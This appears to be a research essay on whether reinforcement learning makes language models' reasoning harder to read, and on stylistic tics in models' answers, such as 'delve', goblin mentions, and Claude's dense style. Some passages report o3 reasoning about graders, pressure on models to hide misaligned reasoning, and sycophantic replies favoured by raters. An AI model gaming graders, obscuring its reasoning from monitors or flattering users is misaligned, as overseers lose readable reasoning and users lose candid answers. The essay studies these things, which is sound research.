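Claude is the most disputed example. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly supervised its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning until recently, but not for Claude 4.5 or later. If large-scale reinforcement learning always made unsupervised reasoning illegible, the newer models' reasoning should be harder to read than that of their predecessors, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of this. The newer models still began with supervised training on reasoning from the older ones, which could have been enough to keep their own reasoning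 readable.

Participants on both sides of the dispute accept that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to the program that assigns rewards in some training episodes of several recent models. That program had no instructions about the reasoning, but it could still have given higher rewards to answers whose reasoning looked good. Schoen also suspects spillover, in which training a model to give pleasant answers changes its reasoning too, because the same network produces both. Mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread in much the same way.

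Recent Claude models show that reasoning can stay readable through a great deal of reinforcement learning, but they can't show whether it would have done so if it had been completely hidden from the reward or if the models had started from different text.

### What a laboratory could publish

Developers' current assurances are too general to decide between the two views. According to METR's summary of OpenAI's statements, which METR did not verify, no direct training pressure pushed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning. That could be true even if OpenAI rewarded tidy prose or fine-tuned the model on tidy examples. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning. This assurance is more useful, but inherited text and spillover could still have shaped how Astra writes.

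A fuller account would list, for each stage of training, whether anything that assigned reward had access to the reasoning, and in what share of episodes. It would also give any length penalty and state whether the training data included earlier models' reasoning and, if so, how the developer had filtered it. Most of this would require only record-keeping, not new experiments.

Saved checkpoints would show when a habit appeared. The developer could ask the model the same ordinary questions before reinforcement learning, at several points during it and after safety training, then publish a random sample of the reasoning from each stage. OpenAI has released a few complete o3 transcripts from the end of capability training, but they come from alignment tests. Schoen says o3 also reasoned a lot about graders on normal coding tasks, though hardly at all on very simple ones or in single-turn chats.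 Readers can't yet judge how strange its language was on those coding tasks.

Checkpoints from one run still can't separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the reward. To do that, a developer would have to train at least four versions of a model. Two would start from clean, readable reasoning and two from reasoning with o3's habits. One version in each pair would get a reward for readable language, and the other would have its reasoning hidden from everything that assigns reward. None would have a length penalty, which could shorten the wording by itself. Each version would need several random seeds.

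The version with a clean start and hidden reasoning would be the most informative. Schoen's view predicts that its wording will drift from ordinary English in most runs, while nostalgebraist's allows it to stay close. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how much drift counts and on a measure that detects "watchers" as well as "marinade".

An academic group could do this with a small open model, but a negative result would not show whether drift appears only after much longer training on harder tasks. A leading developer could answer that question by adding one run with hidden reasoning to its normal work, using a model a fraction of the size of its largest.

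## Drifting style in the answers people read

A developer can hide a model's reasoning from everything that assigns reward, but not its final answers, because the reward scores those. For open-ended requests, the score often comes from a reward model trained on human raters' choices. Nobody tells the raters how often an answer should use the word "delve", but they may unknowingly prefer answers that contain it. So when a stylistic habit spreads, the developer has to find out whether it had no effect on the reward or raised it without anyone noticing.

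### Why chatbots "delve"

In PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words of abstracts in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched the database for similar jumps and listed 50 words whose rise, unlike that of "omicron", had no obvious explanation. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had, including "intricate" and "underscores".

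The 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so the model probably didn't copy their frequency from its training text. Juzek and Ward found no support for the popular theory that "delve" is common in the English of the people who rate answers, in Nigeria for example. They checked a collection of national varieties of English, but most of its samples have only about a million words, too few to measure words this rare.

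Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the stage of training that introduces such words. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, Base and Instruct, the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. Only Instruct had preference training. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The 0.6 represents only one or two uses, so the exact ratio for "nuanced" means little. But of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the real second halves.

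So the overuse appears somewhere between Base and Instruct. Instruct went through instruction tuning and safety training as well as preference training, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Whether raters prefer the words

If preference training is responsible, raters should prefer text that contains the words. In their first study, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without them. Participants showed no significant preference overall, and they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. ChatGPT had written these abstracts from prompts that required certain words, which may have made them worse.

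For the second study, Llama Instruct wrote hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded any that contained the best-known AI words, then picked 30 pairs of abstracts that were similar in length but differed most in how many of Instruct's overused words they contained. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

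This evidence is weaker than it looks. The main significance test (p < 0.01) treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20 ratings and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this, but they report a test of whether the preference rate differs from 0%, not from 50%. The model's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

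If the preference is real, training can turn it into a habit that readers notice, even though the preference itself is too small for raters to notice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. Training to the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the wordier version over the plainer one by e^(0.096/β), which is 2.6 at β = 0.1 and 6.8 at β = 0.05.

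### Testing a reward for hidden preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses matched pairs to test whether a reward model prefers a particular feature of style, such as jargon. A language model rewrites an answer to add that one feature while keeping the length about the same, and the reward model scores both versions. Counting words in high-scoring answers won't reliably reveal the preference, because features of style tend to occur together, and answers with more jargon may also be longer. People also judge 100 pairs for each feature, which shows whether the reward model's preference matches theirs.

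The benchmark RM-Bench applies the same idea to length and formatting. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it presents good and bad answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A reward model that judges content will pick the good answer whatever style each answer is in. One that relies on length or formatting will do well when the good answer is more elaborate and badly when it is plainer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also studies smaller features of style, including exclamation marks and bold text.

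Reward models may favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward scores with how typical each answer was of various models' writing. Typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% with individual models. These are correlations, so some of those models may simply write better answers.

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer notices that its model keeps writing "load-bearing" and suspects the reward model. It takes 2,000 answers that contain the word and replaces it with "essential", and the average score falls by 0.03. Either the reward model favours the word or any edit makes an answer slightly worse. The developer therefore takes another 2,000 answers that contain "essential" and changes it to "load-bearing", and the average score rises by 0.01. If the word adds h to the score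 and editing subtracts e, then

h + e = 0.03 and h − e = 0.01,

so the word is worth 0.02 and editing costs 0.01.

How much an effect of 0.02 matters depends on the KL penalty. At β = 0.01, it multiplies the odds of using the word by e², or about 7.4, which would raise the word's use from 2% of answers to 13%. Detecting an effect this small takes many pairs. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 2,000 pairs in each direction give h a standard error of about 0.003, but 50 pairs in each direction give one of 0.02, as large as the effect.

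Next, the developer runs the same prompts through checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. A rise from 2% to about 13% would fit the calculation. If the word was already in 13% of answers before reinforcement learning, that frequency came from earlier training. Finally, the developer repeats the training run with new random seeds. Five runs that end between 11% and 15% would confirm that the rise wasn't luck.

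If h had been zero, final shares scattered between 0.5% and 6% would have suggested sampling noise. A rise in every run would instead have suggested coupling, a bias in the algorithm, or a different reward used elsewhere in training.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI attributed its models' mentions of goblins to a reward used elsewhere in training, for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" when using this personality. By OpenAI's figures, Nerdy responses contained on average about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as responses without that personality.

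The habit could spread in two ways to settings where that reward didn't apply. One was through the network's shared parameters. If training raises a rare word's log-odds by the same amount with and without the Nerdy prompt, the word's frequency grows by the same factor in both settings, which is close to what OpenAI observed.

The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning on model outputs. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of the word "frog" were legitimate. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

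OpenAI's evidence is good but weaker than a matched pair would be. The answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have been responding to the playfulness. Comparing the rewards for otherwise identical answers, one with "goblin" and one with "bug", would settle this. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, so even if later models stop mentioning goblins, outsiders won't know which change mattered more. OpenAI doesn't report any loss of performance from either change.

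### What users call Claudish

The evidence about Claude's style is less complete and consists largely of users' reports. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for "Claudish", describes it in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* as compact technical terms, such as "gated on", packed into short statements about complicated relationships. *Compile by Training* (2026), which presents the translator, adds explicit contrasts and compounds such as "X-shaped". Others describe Claude's voice differently. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) complains of short, punchy sentences. These habits may well have different causes.

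*Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) collects complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In July 2025, Claude Code asked a user whether to delete some code, and when the user typed "Yes please", it replied "You're absolutely right!" Human raters probably favoured this habit, since Anthropic had found in 2023 that they tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

The apparent increase in "load-bearing" is harder to explain. One user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6's output and 12.0 in Opus 4.7's. The user's projects could account for part of the difference, but Jadhav found enough similar complaints to make a real increase likely. People still reported the word in Opus 5, even after instructing the model not to use it.

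More systematic measurements cover other kinds of writing. The marketing agency Graphite collected human articles, written before ChatGPT, on 9,974 topics and had each model write its own versions. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that Claude's word choice has moved closer to human writing, while GPT's has moved further away. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, analysed answers from its users' conversations. The table combines Graphite's figures, as reported in Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*, with Arena's, as reported in Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*.

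| Measure | Type of text | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | Articles | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Mannered prose, 0 to 100 (human articles: 6.65) | Articles | 16.75 | 10.57 |
| Expressions at least twice as common as in human articles | Articles | 2,666 | 2,548 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Articles | 2.92 | 0.015 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Chat answers | 15.2 | 0.8 |
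| Words per sentence | Chat answers | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | Chat answers | 453 | 481 |

Opus 5 used about five times as many em dashes in chat as in articles. This supports the advice in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) to compare a model's prose only with human writing that has a similar purpose and audience. Neither study looked at coding sessions, where people complain most about "load-bearing", so neither really measures Claudish. Claude Opus 5 also produced the scores for mannered prose (metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement), and it may not judge its own habits reliably.

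After one habit is removed, a similar one often seems to take its place. According to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*, Opus 5.5 mostly stopped using "it's not X, it's Y" but started using "it's more than an X, it's a Y". It also writes "this matters" 116 times as often as people do. One would expect such substitutions if developers penalise a particular phrase while another part of the reward still favours its rhetorical effect.

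### Writing for other models

Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, has offered an explanation for why Claude's writing got worse. According to *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in September 2026, he said that after Opus 4.6 the company concentrated more on maths and code, and trained its models heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models. Some rewards favoured text that an AI reader could use, and others text that people could follow. A language model can keep track of far more at once than a person can, so prose that suits it seems overloaded to human readers.

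On this account, the reward favoured the dense style rather than being indifferent to it, because the reader whose understanding counted was another model. That fits Deng's description of Claudish better than it fits cmart's. It also avoids cmart's objection to blaming human raters, that writers have competed for readers for centuries without ending up with Claude's style. Kernion's position gives his account some weight, but he offered no measurements. Anthropic could test it by rewriting dense explanations in plain English with the same content, then comparing how AI readers and human readers score each version.

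Kernion also said that more training on maths and code requires more reward for concise, readable explanations to offset it. Users had concerns about how Opus 5 communicated, according to Oberoi's *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026), and Anthropic evidently worked on this for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says the new model is easier to understand and better at coding, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). So clearer prose doesn't rule out better performance, but too much else changed between the two models to show whether the clearer prose hurt performance. Kernion was happier with Opus 5.5's writing than with that of any model since Opus 4.6, though he didn't think it had surpassed Opus 4.6.
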